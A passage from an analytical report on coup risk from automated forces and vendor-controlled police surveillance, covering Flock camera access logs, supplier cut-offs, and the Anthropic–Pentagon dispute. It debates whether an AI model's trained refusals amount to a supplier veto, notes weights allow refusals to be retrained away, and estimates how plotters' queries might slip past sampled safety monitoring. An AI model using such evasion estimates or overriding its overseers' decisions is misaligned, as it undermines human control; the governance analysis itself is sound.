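Foreign technicians have some advantages for a ruler who fears his own army. They usually have no following among local soldiers and serve no local party, and they can go home if plotters approach them. Bahrain has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, partly because these recruits have no ties to the opposition. But foreign technicians may answer to another government.

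A supplier that opposes a coup can withdraw its support, but how quickly this works depends on what it supplies. If the imaginary fleet lost half its working drones each month, as the Black Hawks roughly did, the effects would be:

| What the supplier cuts off | Effect on the 2,000 drones |
|---|---|
| A server or satellite link needed for every mission | All stop the same day |
| A software licence that it renews every 30 days | All stop within 30 days |
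| Repairs and spare parts | About 1,540 working drones fall to 780 after one month and 200 after three |

Plotters who need 200 drones for a few days would hardly be affected by the loss of repairs, and they could avoid an expired licence by acting just after a renewal. Only a supplier that controls the server or the link could stop them in time, but that supplier could stop a lawful government's drones just as easily at any other time.

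Where suppliers did cut support after a coup, they acted late or only in part:

| Coup | What suppliers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, September 1973 | In 1974 Rolls-Royce workers in Scotland refused to repair engines from Hawker Hunters, the type of jet that had bombed the presidential palace. The US Congress banned arms sales in 1976. | The engines stayed in Scotland for about four years. The junta ruled until 1990. |
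| Egypt, July 2013 | In October the United States held back fighters, helicopters and other weapons but kept supplying spare parts. | Washington released the weapons in 2015. The general who led the coup had become president. |
| Niger, July 2023 | The United States suspended most military aid, and in October formally called the takeover a coup. | The junta ordered American troops out in 2024 and brought in Russian instructors. |

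None of these governments fell because of the cuts. The Egyptian case is the most instructive for an automated force. Washington kept supplying parts while it was trying to show disapproval, because it wanted Egypt's army to keep fighting militants in Sinai. Niger's rulers turned to another supplier.

The evidence for outside pressure in general is better. The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in 2014 that most successful coups since 1991 had led to competitive elections, and that the countries most dependent on Western aid held them soonest. They studied aid of every kind, including the money a junta needs to pay its officials, so their result is little evidence of whether withdrawing mechanics would work.

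American law also does not require Washington to cut aid after a self-coup, the kind of coup that automation makes most plausible. The requirement applies when the military helps to depose an elected head of government. When Tunisia's president suspended parliament in July 2021, with soldiers blocking its gates, the United States did not apply the law.

Suppliers have also put pressure on elected governments. Before the Chilean coup, the United States cut economic aid to President Salvador Allende's government while continuing to aid the army that later overthrew him. In March 2025 it suspended weapons deliveries to Ukraine and intelligence sharing for about a week to push the Ukrainian government towards peace talks. A foreign supplier will therefore restrain the usurpers it dislikes and may help the ones it prefers. A country that wants an outside check on its own leaders would do better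 to have its parliament or courts, rather than the foreign supplier, decide whether to renew the drones' licence.

### Training, source code, parts and supervision

A government's most obvious protection against a supplier's withdrawal is to train its own technicians, but the Afghan case shows that a training programme may not make it independent. When the United States hired contractors to maintain Afghanistan's C-130 transport planes, it expected them to train Afghan crews as well, but the contract set no training goals. A separate safety rule barred Afghans from working on aircraft that carried American advisers.

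A better programme prepared Afghans for the A-29 attack plane. Its American trainers served three-year tours, teaching students in Georgia and then going with them to Afghanistan. By 2018 the pilots hit their targets 88% of the time. The Pentagon then ended all training of Afghan pilots in the United States because students on an English course in Texas kept disappearing. Although the programme succeeded with pilots, the Afghan air force still relied exclusively on contractors to maintain the A-29, according to Task & Purpose.

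Counting trained staff is therefore a poor test of independence. A list of the 152 Afghans assigned to the Black Hawks would have looked reassuring. A force could instead send its contractors away for two weeks every few months and count how many drones its own people kept flying. If 60 of the imaginary force's 150 maintainers were contractors and they left, each of the other 90 would have to maintain 22 drones instead of 13, which might be possible for a while if they knew how to do the work.

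A force's own technicians may not be allowed to repair its equipment, or may lack the manuals. GAO found in 2023 that the American armed forces did not have all the technical data they needed to repair their F-35s. Both houses of Congress included "right to repair" clauses in their drafts of the 2026 defence act, which would have made it easier for the military to get such data from suppliers, but the final act left them out. According to Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the final act did create managers responsible for supporting weapons throughout their lives, including managing the intellectual property involved.

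For software, the government needs the source code, the tools that build it and the ability to sign the finished software. If only the supplier has the signing key, the drones will reject the government's own software fixes. The force should regularly build the software from its copy, because a copy that does not build is useless once the supplier has gone. For an AI model, the government would also need the weights and the training data. Another section of the 2026 act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, orders the Pentagon to write security rules for contractors that build or host its AI. The rules must cover source code, model weights and insider threats. They are meant to protect the code and weights from theft and tampering, and do not entitle the government to a copy.

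Owning the source code increases coup risk, because once the force can change and sign its own software, its 40 programmers gain much of the power that the supplier had. A government that mostly fears the supplier should accept that risk, as long as it has already set up the reviews and split the signing keys.

Stocks of spare parts give a force time to find and train replacement technicians. A new technician might need 200 days for a full clearance and another six months of training, so a force that lost its contractors would need parts for more than a year, and some batteries would deteriorate in that time. Software updates to counter new jammers cannot be stored in advance, so in a war like Ukraine's the drones might be of little use within three months even with full warehouses. Buying from suppliers in two countries would keep part of the fleet working if one supplier withdrew, but the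 force would then have to monitor two sets of outsiders.

Outside engineers still need supervised access to fix faults that only the manufacturer understands. The force can improve on the escort system by asking the engineer to send his commands in advance as a script. One of the force's own programmers would read the script, try it on a single grounded drone and then run it, and the log would record both names. If nobody on the staff can explain what a script does, the force should not run it on the fleet. How often the staff cannot explain a script is a good measure of how dependent the force has become on outside engineers.

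## Limiting vendors' access to police surveillance systems

American police forces usually rent the cameras they use to read number plates. The company installs the cameras, stores the pictures on servers it controls, and runs the search software, which it changes when it likes. Officers log in through a web page. The company's staff can often fix faults and set up accounts for new officers from inside the force's own account, so some of them have administrator powers.

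Makers of police equipment used to have no live control over what they had sold, according to *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) (Stanley and Yu, 2026). Now a company can remotely disable a camera in a dispute over fees. Three companies, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Flock Safety, are competing to supply most of the systems a police department relies on. Flock, the best-known seller of license plate readers, also sells video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and software for emergency calls.

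A force can instead keep its recordings on servers in its own building. The vendor then sees nothing unless the force gives its engineers access. But a small town would have to hire people to run the servers, and with only one or two of them it could not divide their powers. It would also lose the nationwide search, which is much of what police are paying for because a stolen car may be several states away by morning.

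### The FBI's rules for suppliers' staff

Police forces that use the FBI's databases of wanted people, stolen cars and criminal records must follow the bureau's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy, and so must their suppliers. Suppliers' employees who can see this information unencrypted and without an escort must pass a fingerprint check against criminal records. They must also sign a certificate tied to the security addendum, a standard set of terms in the supplier's contract, agreeing to use the information only for the purposes of that contract and accepting that misuse can lead to dismissal or prosecution.

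The force must also log what users do and protect the logs from tampering. The latest version of the policy tells forces to give people only the access their work requires, and they have until October 2027 to comply with all of it, according to H.C. van Pelt's *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*. Van Pelt writes for Have I Been Flocked, a website that campaigns against Flock and publishes many of its customers' records.

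A fingerprint check will catch a convicted thief, but it is much shallower than a security clearance and does not assess loyalty. The certificates that employees sign are hard to manage because each covers only one contract, and Flock reports about 6,000 government customers. If 28 employees signed for every customer, they would produce 168,000 certificates. Some states keep one certificate and one background check per employee on file for all their police forces. If all 50 states did so, the total would fall to 1,400, but employees would be promising to respect contracts they had never read.

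A list that Story County, Iowa, produced in December 2025 names 28 Flock employees. Van Pelt, in *Twenty-Eight*, doubts that it is complete, because every legible first name begins with A, B or C. If a fifth to a quarter of the staff have such names, the full list would have 112 to 140 people. The county may have released only the first pages, so the list doesn't prove that Flock let unchecked employees into the system. Still, a police chief could not use it to find out who can enter her force's account.

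The rules protect information that comes from the FBI, such as a list of stolen cars, so they probably don't cover live video of a swimming pool.

### What residents of Dunwoody found

Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, has used Flock for years. The police can also see private cameras whose owners agree to share them, including those of the Marcus Jewish Community Center. A resident, Jason Hunyar, filed dozens of public records requests over four months, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). One of them got him a log of activity in the city's account from January 2025 to March 2026, which he analysed in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*

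Hunyar found that Flock's sales staff had been opening live cameras in Dunwoody. One vice-president for business development had viewed live or recorded footage 185 times, across all the city's cameras. Hunyar told the city council that Flock employees had taken more than 414 recorded actions in the account since the start of 2025, according to van Pelt's *Transcript for Dunwoody, GA, Council Meeting* (2026). He also said the city wanted $5.4 million to produce records of who had searched its data in 2025 and why.

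A February 2026 list of the account's users includes 12 Flock employees. Van Pelt reports in *The Platform* that six of them had "Owner" rights, the same as a police administrator's. Four of the six worked in product management and two were engineers. Several Flock employees had accounts set up as if they worked for the Dunwoody police, so other forces that checked their own logs would have seen Dunwoody's name on these employees' searches.

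The log is good evidence of who opened which camera and when. Much of what critics concluded from it goes further:

| What the log records | What critics infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| On 30 September 2025 the vice-president opened a camera in the centre's gymnastics room, and no other camera that day | Flock staff were spying on children | A sales demonstration |
| On 23 July a sales manager opened a pool camera, then nothing for three and a half hours | He may have watched for hours | He may have closed it after seconds, since the log omits when viewing ends |
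| The police had let 1,271 outside agencies view live cameras, but no outside viewing appears | The log misses outside viewers | None of them looked |
| Flock staff switched off the extra login check for some users and removed some users from search audits | The company was weakening oversight | Support work that the police had asked for |

Hunyar withdrew some entries after records showed him that the searches had a police purpose. He also found that the centre's cameras, which the system labelled "Do Not Share", were open to three outside agencies because of a mistake by the police.

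### Flock's explanation and the new contract

Flock confirmed that its staff had used the cameras for sales demonstrations. According to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, the company said that Dunwoody belonged to a programme in which cities let selected employees show products to other customers, and that some engineers could enter accounts "with customer permission" to fix faults. In *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, Thomas (2026) wrote for the company that "the camera was only viewed once" and that critics were calling innocent employees predators. The gymnastics camera may have been viewed only once, but the log shows that a second employee opened the pool camera two months earlier.

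The company is probably right about the purpose. Van Pelt also published the vice-president's searches of the plate readers and other cameras. The search terms include "unicycle", "ice cream truck" and "rocket car", which someone might well type in a demonstration but a stalker would not. A few searches by other employees are harder to explain. One employee looked up the same Georgia number plate five times in ten weeks, each time across almost 900 agencies and without a case number. The car could have been her own, used as a test.

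But Flock had also promised on its website that nobody from the company was "accessing or monitoring your footage". Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026) reported that Mayor Lynn Deutsch said she was "concerned and perplexed" when she learned of the viewings, although the city's previous agreement had allowed demonstrations. Flock has apologised to the community centre, which owned the cameras. According to van Pelt, the city never gave Hunyar the demonstration agreement, so residents could not check what it allowed.

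The city had already assessed the company's security in March. City of Dunwoody (2026) gave Flock green scores for its controls on remote access by its own staff and for having no backdoor accounts, with "no evidence" written beside both. That could mean the city saw no sign of a problem or that it saw no proof of the controls. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody Flock contract deferred again over security and legal concerns* (2026) reported a lack of evidence for controls on misuse, which suggests the second meaning. A city shouldn't give a supplier a green score for a control it has not seen working.

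On 13 April the council voted unanimously to renew its agreement with Flock for 12 months. Under the new agreement Flock may not use the city's cameras for demonstrations or its data to train models, and must report security breaches. These are real gains for a small customer. The ban on demonstrations removes one reason for Flock's staff to enter the city's account, but van Pelt found nothing in the agreement that bars them from doing so. Van Pelt also found that it gives Flock a licence to use the city's data to "support and improve" its products.

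### Mountain View's sharing settings

Police policy in Mountain View, California, required the chief or his deputy to approve each agency that could search the city's license plate readers, and barred agencies outside the state. According to City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned on a nationwide search setting for the first camera without telling the police, and several federal agencies used it between August and November 2024. Flock had kept no records for that period, so nobody can establish whether those agencies received any plate data.

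Statewide search was also enabled on 29 of the city's 30 cameras until the police found it and shut it off on 5 January 2026. Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) reports about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 Californian agencies, or roughly 1,200 a day for more than a year. The board says the searches went unnoticed because nobody was reading the access logs. The police discovered them through their own audit.

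Flock told the city that it had improved its systems, and it had already announced that it would stop adding federal users to statewide and nationwide searches (Flock Safety, 2025). The police chief turned off all 30 cameras on 2 February, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract. The city said the cameras had helped officers investigate burglaries, home break-ins and a reported kidnapping.

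No employee needed to be disloyal for this to happen. The force had written a strict policy, but the company held the switch.

### Scottish police data in Microsoft's cloud

Scotland's system for sharing digital evidence between police, prosecutors and courts has a similar weakness. Axon supplies the system, and Microsoft's public cloud hosts it. Based on documents released under freedom of information law, the trade publication Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that Microsoft had told Scottish police bodies it could not guarantee their data would stay in the United Kingdom. British law restricts sending police data abroad. Microsoft later declined to tell them how and where it would process data in its office software, citing commercial confidentiality.

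The documents show that a national police force could not find out, even by asking, which countries' staff might handle its files. They contain no sign that anyone at Microsoft misused Scottish evidence. Large cloud companies share support work between countries, as the Pentagon learned, and a single police force is too small a customer to change that.

### What a police force can demand

A force that wants to keep a hosted system can ask that the supplier's staff have no permanent accounts, only time-limited access that an officer approves for a particular fault. The system would log each session under the engineer's own name and employer. This would have kept sales staff out of Dunwoody's cameras with little effort, because an officer would presumably have refused a request to view the gymnastics room camera.

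It would do less against an administrator of the company's own servers, who can reach the stored data without going through the customer's account. Stanley and Yu point out that a company that writes the software can also build a way in that leaves no trace its customers can see. The technical answer is to encrypt the data with keys that only the force holds. This would also shorten the list of employees who need FBI checks, which apply only to people who can see the information unencrypted. But the company's computers could not then search the pictures for a plate or a blue van, so encryption suits old evidence better than live searches.

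A force can also require its own copy of the logs, so that it doesn't depend on what the company chooses to show. It can require the logs to cover the company's staff as well as police officers, and to record when each viewing ends. In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, plates and search reasons from the logs that agencies see of each other's searches, saying this protected investigations and officers. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counted more than 1,000 searches of Dunwoody's cameras in 2025 by accounts linked to Flock, some with the operator's identity blacked out. The Berkeley board recommends that police review the logs at least once a month.

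Outside audits vary in what they test. Minnesota Security Consortium's *Woodbury Public Safety 2026 Flock ALPR Audit Executive Summary* (2026) describes a check of one Minnesota city's system, including its user accounts and the 30-day limit on storing data. Flock Safety pays a security firm, Bishop Fox, to attack its platform and look for weaknesses. That is good practice against hackers, but an employee with a valid login can reach data without exploiting any weakness. An audit of vendor staff's access would start from the company's full list of staff who can reach customers' data, then compare it with each customer's log. Hunyar found that Flock staff had created accounts in Dunwoody's system that were missing from the city's list of users, so an audit could not rely on the city's list alone.

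A police force also needs to be able to end its contract with a vendor. The contract that Berkeley was considering in March 2026 let the city end it early only if Flock failed to repair a serious breach within 30 days or went out of business. Flock could end it if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. The contract capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme, and allowed the company to change the platform without the city's consent. The board asked for nine amendments, including a right to end the contract on reasonable notice, written consent before Flock changes who can see data, fines for unauthorised access, and proof that Flock had deleted the city's data when the contract ended.

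Another amendment would require the city's consent before Flock transferred the contract to a new owner. This amendment matters most for preventing coups, because someone who wanted access to many police systems could buy the company instead of recruiting its engineers. A police force that leaves a vendor should also be able to cut the power to the cameras on its own. According to the board, Eugene, Oregon, learned from a resident that Flock had reactivated a camera after the police ordered it off.

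### Flock's August 2026 rules

On 13 August 2026 Flock announced that every police customer must adopt new safeguards by the end of the year. One is Audit Assistance, a tool that flags odd patterns, such as an officer searching for one plate under several case numbers (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). The system will lock out flagged users until an administrator approves their return. Officers must attach a case number to every search, except in emergencies, and the recommended storage time falls from 30 days to seven. Cities can also choose the offences for which outside agencies may search their data, which lets them block immigration searches.

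The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU welcomed the shorter storage time but called the other changes "retreads" of inadequate measures, according to Fortune (2026).

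Both accounts describe rules for police officers but none for Flock's staff. The tool looks for suspicious plate searches, so it would miss a salesman who opens a live camera. The new offence filter would have given Mountain View a better setting, but that setting would still be on Flock's computers. Shorter storage is the only change that limits everyone, including Flock's employees, because nobody can look up deleted data.

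### What the access would be worth to someone seizing power

Plotters with access to police cameras and plate readers would still need a way to arrest people. A leader attempting a self-coup could order the police to run the searches and would not need the vendor's help. Access through the vendor is more useful to plotters who do not control the police, or who do not want the police to know what they are looking for.

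Plotters who wanted to find the cars of 500 legislators, judges and generals in the week before a coup would need a little over eight hours with one nationwide account, at one minute a search. The searches would be easy to miss. By the time WSB-TV reported on Dunwoody's cameras, more than 17 million searches had included them, mostly because other forces were searching the whole country at once, and 500 would be one in 34,000 of those. If every city ran its own system, the plotters would need help in each city. If the system stored records for seven days instead of thirty, they would see where a general's car went on one Monday instead of four.

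An administrator with rights like those of the six Owners in Dunwoody could do more on the day itself, such as locking the police out of their cameras, creating accounts for the plotters under the force's name and switching off safeguards. In a training video that van Pelt describes, a Flock employee opens the live account of the police in Olympia, Washington, from what appears to be a list of all the company's customers. If it is such a list, one login could give access to the police accounts of many cities.

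After a coup, the new rulers could use Flock's software to find protesters, since it can search for a bumper sticker or a person's clothing. Thomas writes that the software blocks slurs, and that searches touching on free speech bring up a warning and go to a superior for review. But Flock controls that filter and could change it. The Berkeley board cites a finding that police agencies had already logged searches connected with political demonstrations in 2025.

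There is no public evidence that anyone at Flock has used the company's access for political ends. Plotters could learn much of the same information from phone location data or by waiting outside a general's house. Flock's access would probably save them time but not determine whether they succeeded, and a company chief who opposed them could cut off their accounts.

The danger would be greater if forces bought armed drones on the same terms. If the imaginary force rented its control software from a company, and six of the company's administrators had access to the force's account, 31 people instead of 25 could do something dangerous alone. The chance that at least one was disloyal would rise from 22% to 27%. If the same six people had access to every customer's account, plotters who recruited one of them could reach every customer's fleet.

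## Handling engineers who refuse or protest

A history of defying managers can count against an applicant for a clearance, so a loyalty check may remove the engineers who would refuse to help a coup. Signing a petition against a deployment might also count against them. A security officer could reasonably be concerned by either, because an engineer who would ground the drones to protect parliament might also ground them to stop a lawful war.

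In the imaginary force, each of the ten administrators has a 20% chance of being willing to ground the fleet to stop a president's coup, so there is an 89% chance that at least one would be willing. If vetting and dismissals cut each administrator's chance to 5%, the chance of having at least one willing administrator would fall to 40%. The force would run just as well from day to day, so nobody would notice the change.

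### What soldiers and employees owe

In most democracies a soldier must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. In 1971 an American court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he was following orders. German law forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders is harder to apply to software work than to an order to shoot prisoners, which is obviously unlawful. An order to add a colonel to the list of commanders looks like routine work, and the engineer may not know what the colonel is planning. American military law also presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one and turns out to be wrong can go to prison.

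Most engineers in an automated force would probably be civilians, and their position is different:

| | Soldier | Government employee (US) | Contractor's employee (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she leave? | Not at will | Yes | Yes |
| Must she refuse an unlawful order? | Yes, if it is manifestly unlawful | No special duty, though helping a coup is a crime | The same |
| What does she risk by refusing? | Court-martial | Her job and clearance | Her job and clearance |
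| What protects her? | She can argue that the order was unlawful | A law against punishing staff who refuse to break the law | A law that protects reports to certain officials, and refusals much less clearly |

A contractor's employee can quit more easily than a soldier, but she has less reason to stay and object. If she has a security clearance, telling a newspaper about a secret order may be a crime.

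### Protests at Google and Microsoft

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to write software that picks out people and vehicles in drone video. After the news spread inside the company in early 2018, about 4,000 of its 85,000 employees signed a letter asking it to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

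The staff won most of what they asked for, but the Pentagon still got its software. Other companies took over the work, and the data analysis company Palantir built the system that now carries the Maven name. Google also returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and the Pentagon's AI portal now offers Google's models.

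No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft staff, demanded that the company end all contracts with the Israeli military (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). The group says more than 1,500 employees signed its petition. In 2025 protesters interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event and its developers' conference, then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed at least five people that year.

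In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The report drew on leaked company documents. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had withdrawn some storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, so the people who leaked information may have achieved more than those who occupied an office. Microsoft kept the rest of the Israeli military as a customer, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

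### Anthropic's two limits

In the third case, a company refused rather than its staff. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, under terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's vetting agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of checks, with both limits in place.

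In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth applied the label, which the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

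The government argued that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer, writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may turn down the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses. Michael also said the limits would bind weapons makers that use Claude, so the department could not escape them just by not buying Claude itself.

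Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude during the incidents and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found no evidence that Anthropic had acted to stop any operation.

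The two limits were only written terms. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off, and the government no longer claims that Anthropic could. A president who broke the terms could have kept using Claude, and Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the news. The limits were therefore weak protection against a coup, but they also threatened operations less than the government first claimed.

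But the government's fear had some basis, because Anthropic decides how to train each new model and nobody can certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. The same is true of every supplier, as the government conceded in California.

### Where the case stands

The government labelled Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on the two labels. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one label, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. She also blocked the wider ban on Anthropic's products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

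Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", whereas the one in California refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore did not need to find bad intent. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. Steptoe reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too.

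Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk and that its terms ruled out weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)), but RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, had reported that Anthropic allowed it.

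The ruling could discourage other employers from supporting staff who refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company is now a supply chain risk if it will not send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. A drone contractor that backed its engineers' refusal to prepare the fleet for use at home might face the same question. The court was considering limits on lawful uses, and attacking parliament is not lawful, but during a coup the department would be telling its contractors what the law allowed.

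### OpenAI's engineers "in the loop"

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI says the agreement gives more protection than Anthropic's contract did, because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and cleared OpenAI staff will be "in the loop".

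The published contract language is looser than that list. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", and the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. In March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The contract also bars use in domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That act generally keeps the US Army from policing civilians, but the Insurrection Act lets a president order troops to do so. A president attempting a self-coup would probably invoke it.

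OpenAI promised to provide engineers to help the government and researchers to monitor safety. It did not say in its announcement how many there are or whether they can read what officers ask the models. Since the filters run on every request, OpenAI could in principle see far more than Anthropic could, but people could read only a sample. Suppose ten researchers each read 200 exchanges a day out of a million. If a plotter asked the model to trace 500 legislators, judges and generals, one request for each, there would be a 63% chance that a researcher read at least one, but a single request about one judge might not look suspicious.

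OpenAI pays these researchers and can reassign them, and the government can revoke their clearances. A researcher who saw something alarming could tell her managers or a cleared official, but she could not lawfully tell the public.

OpenAI does not claim that its staff can stop a particular use of its model themselves. The remedy it names is ending the contract, which its executives would decide. They could act quickly, because OpenAI runs the model and can cut off access the same day. OpenAI therefore has more practical power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon accepted its terms. The government's defenders could reply that a supplier's willingness to interfere matters more than its ability.

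### When a refusal works

None of these refusals denied the armed forces what they wanted for long. Google's management gave way to protesters who had the support of 5% of the staff, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. The Pentagon also had a replacement for Anthropic on the day the deadline passed. Similarly, foreign governments that withdrew support after coups failed to bring down the new rulers.

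A small group did better at Google in 2018. Nine engineers reportedly declined to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. The engineers' skills were hard to replace, and they acted together to refuse their own work. The Iranian air force technicians who refused to arm aircraft in 1979 were in a similar position.

If ten of the imaginary force's 150 maintainers stopped work, each of the others would look after 14 drones instead of 13, with little disruption. If those ten were the administrators, the force could be in trouble within hours.

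Refusing to work might stop a coup even where it would fail as a protest, because plotters usually have only days to replace engineers, while the Pentagon had months or years to replace Google. But plotters might replace likely refusers beforehand, so legislators should worry if several administrators or key holders lose their posts within a few weeks, especially if their replacements come from one office.

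### What coding agents change

Plotters no longer need a willing programmer if an AI agent will write the bad change for them. AI already writes most of the changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A strike by all 40 programmers would probably not stop someone who needed only one altered file.

An AI agent cannot replace the people who must approve a change if the drones themselves check for those people's signatures. Suppose that each key holder independently has a 50% chance of refusing to sign an update meant for a coup. If any one of three holders can sign alone, the update is blocked only if all three refuse, which has a 12.5% chance. If the drones need signatures from three of five holders, three refusals are enough to block it, and the chance rises to 50%. This safeguard works only if no AI agent holds a key and nobody can quickly appoint a new key holder.

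A supplier could also train a coding agent to refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power, which would replace some of the human resistance that automation removes. However, anyone who has the model's weights can usually retrain it to stop refusing. The Washington ruling also gives American suppliers a reason not to train models to refuse, because the court counted trained refusals as a risk even when the company meant well.

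### Giving engineers a safe way to refuse

An engineer who receives a suspicious order needs someone to call who is outside her chain of command and cleared to hear the details. In the United States she can go to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress. But an inspector whom the leader can dismiss is little help against that leader. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A parliamentary office or a court would be safer, provided it took calls at night. Inspectors can test whether it does by sending in invented reports and timing the replies.

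A state can also give engineers a right to decline certain tasks without losing their jobs or clearances. The right should cover only a few tasks, such as preparing drones for use against people inside the country or changing who may command them. Otherwise engineers could use it to refuse any policy they dislike. Engineers who decline should be able to stay in the same post, because if they move to other work, the sensitive posts will gradually fill with people who never decline. The force should also not ask for objections in advance, because plotters could use a list of objectors to decide whom to remove.

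Engineers should also have to record every refusal and send a copy to the outside office. Without a record, a manager can keep asking until someone agrees. Suppose that 90% of programmers would refuse to approve a change that gives plotters command. A manager who needs two approvals and can ask all 39 colleagues of the engineer who wrote it has a 91% chance of getting them. If the system picks two reviewers at random and a refusal blocks the change until the outside office has looked at it, the chance that both approve is 1%.

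Recording refusals also has drawbacks. Some engineers will refuse out of caution or to annoy a manager, and the office will spend time on harmless changes. Others may approve a change they doubt, to avoid paperwork. If the office receives no refusals in a year, inspectors should send through a plainly improper order and see whether anyone objects.

### Whether engineers should have a veto

Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions, which he said did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Many people who dislike his methods would agree with the principle. Voters cannot remove an engineer, and she may be wrong about the law or the facts. Technicians have also used their position against elected leaders, as Venezuela's oil workers did when they tried to force out Hugo Chávez.

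An engineer who refuses to do something herself is different from one who stops everyone else from doing it. Personal refusal is close to what soldiers already have to do when an order is manifestly unlawful, and no government calls that a veto. But a few administrators would have a veto if they could ground the fleet for as long as they liked.

A force could let an engineer's refusal delay an order but not veto it. If she refused a task on the short list, the change would wait up to three days while a court or a parliamentary committee ruled on whether the order was lawful. That delay could be long enough to ruin a coup. If they ruled the order lawful, she would have to step aside and let a colleague carry it out.

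The delay could also be dangerous if an enemy invaded. It should therefore apply only to drones operating inside the country, and parliament could vote to suspend it in a war. Each drone can check its own position to determine whether the delay applies. A president might claim an invasion as a pretext for a coup, but he would still need parliament's vote to lift the delay.

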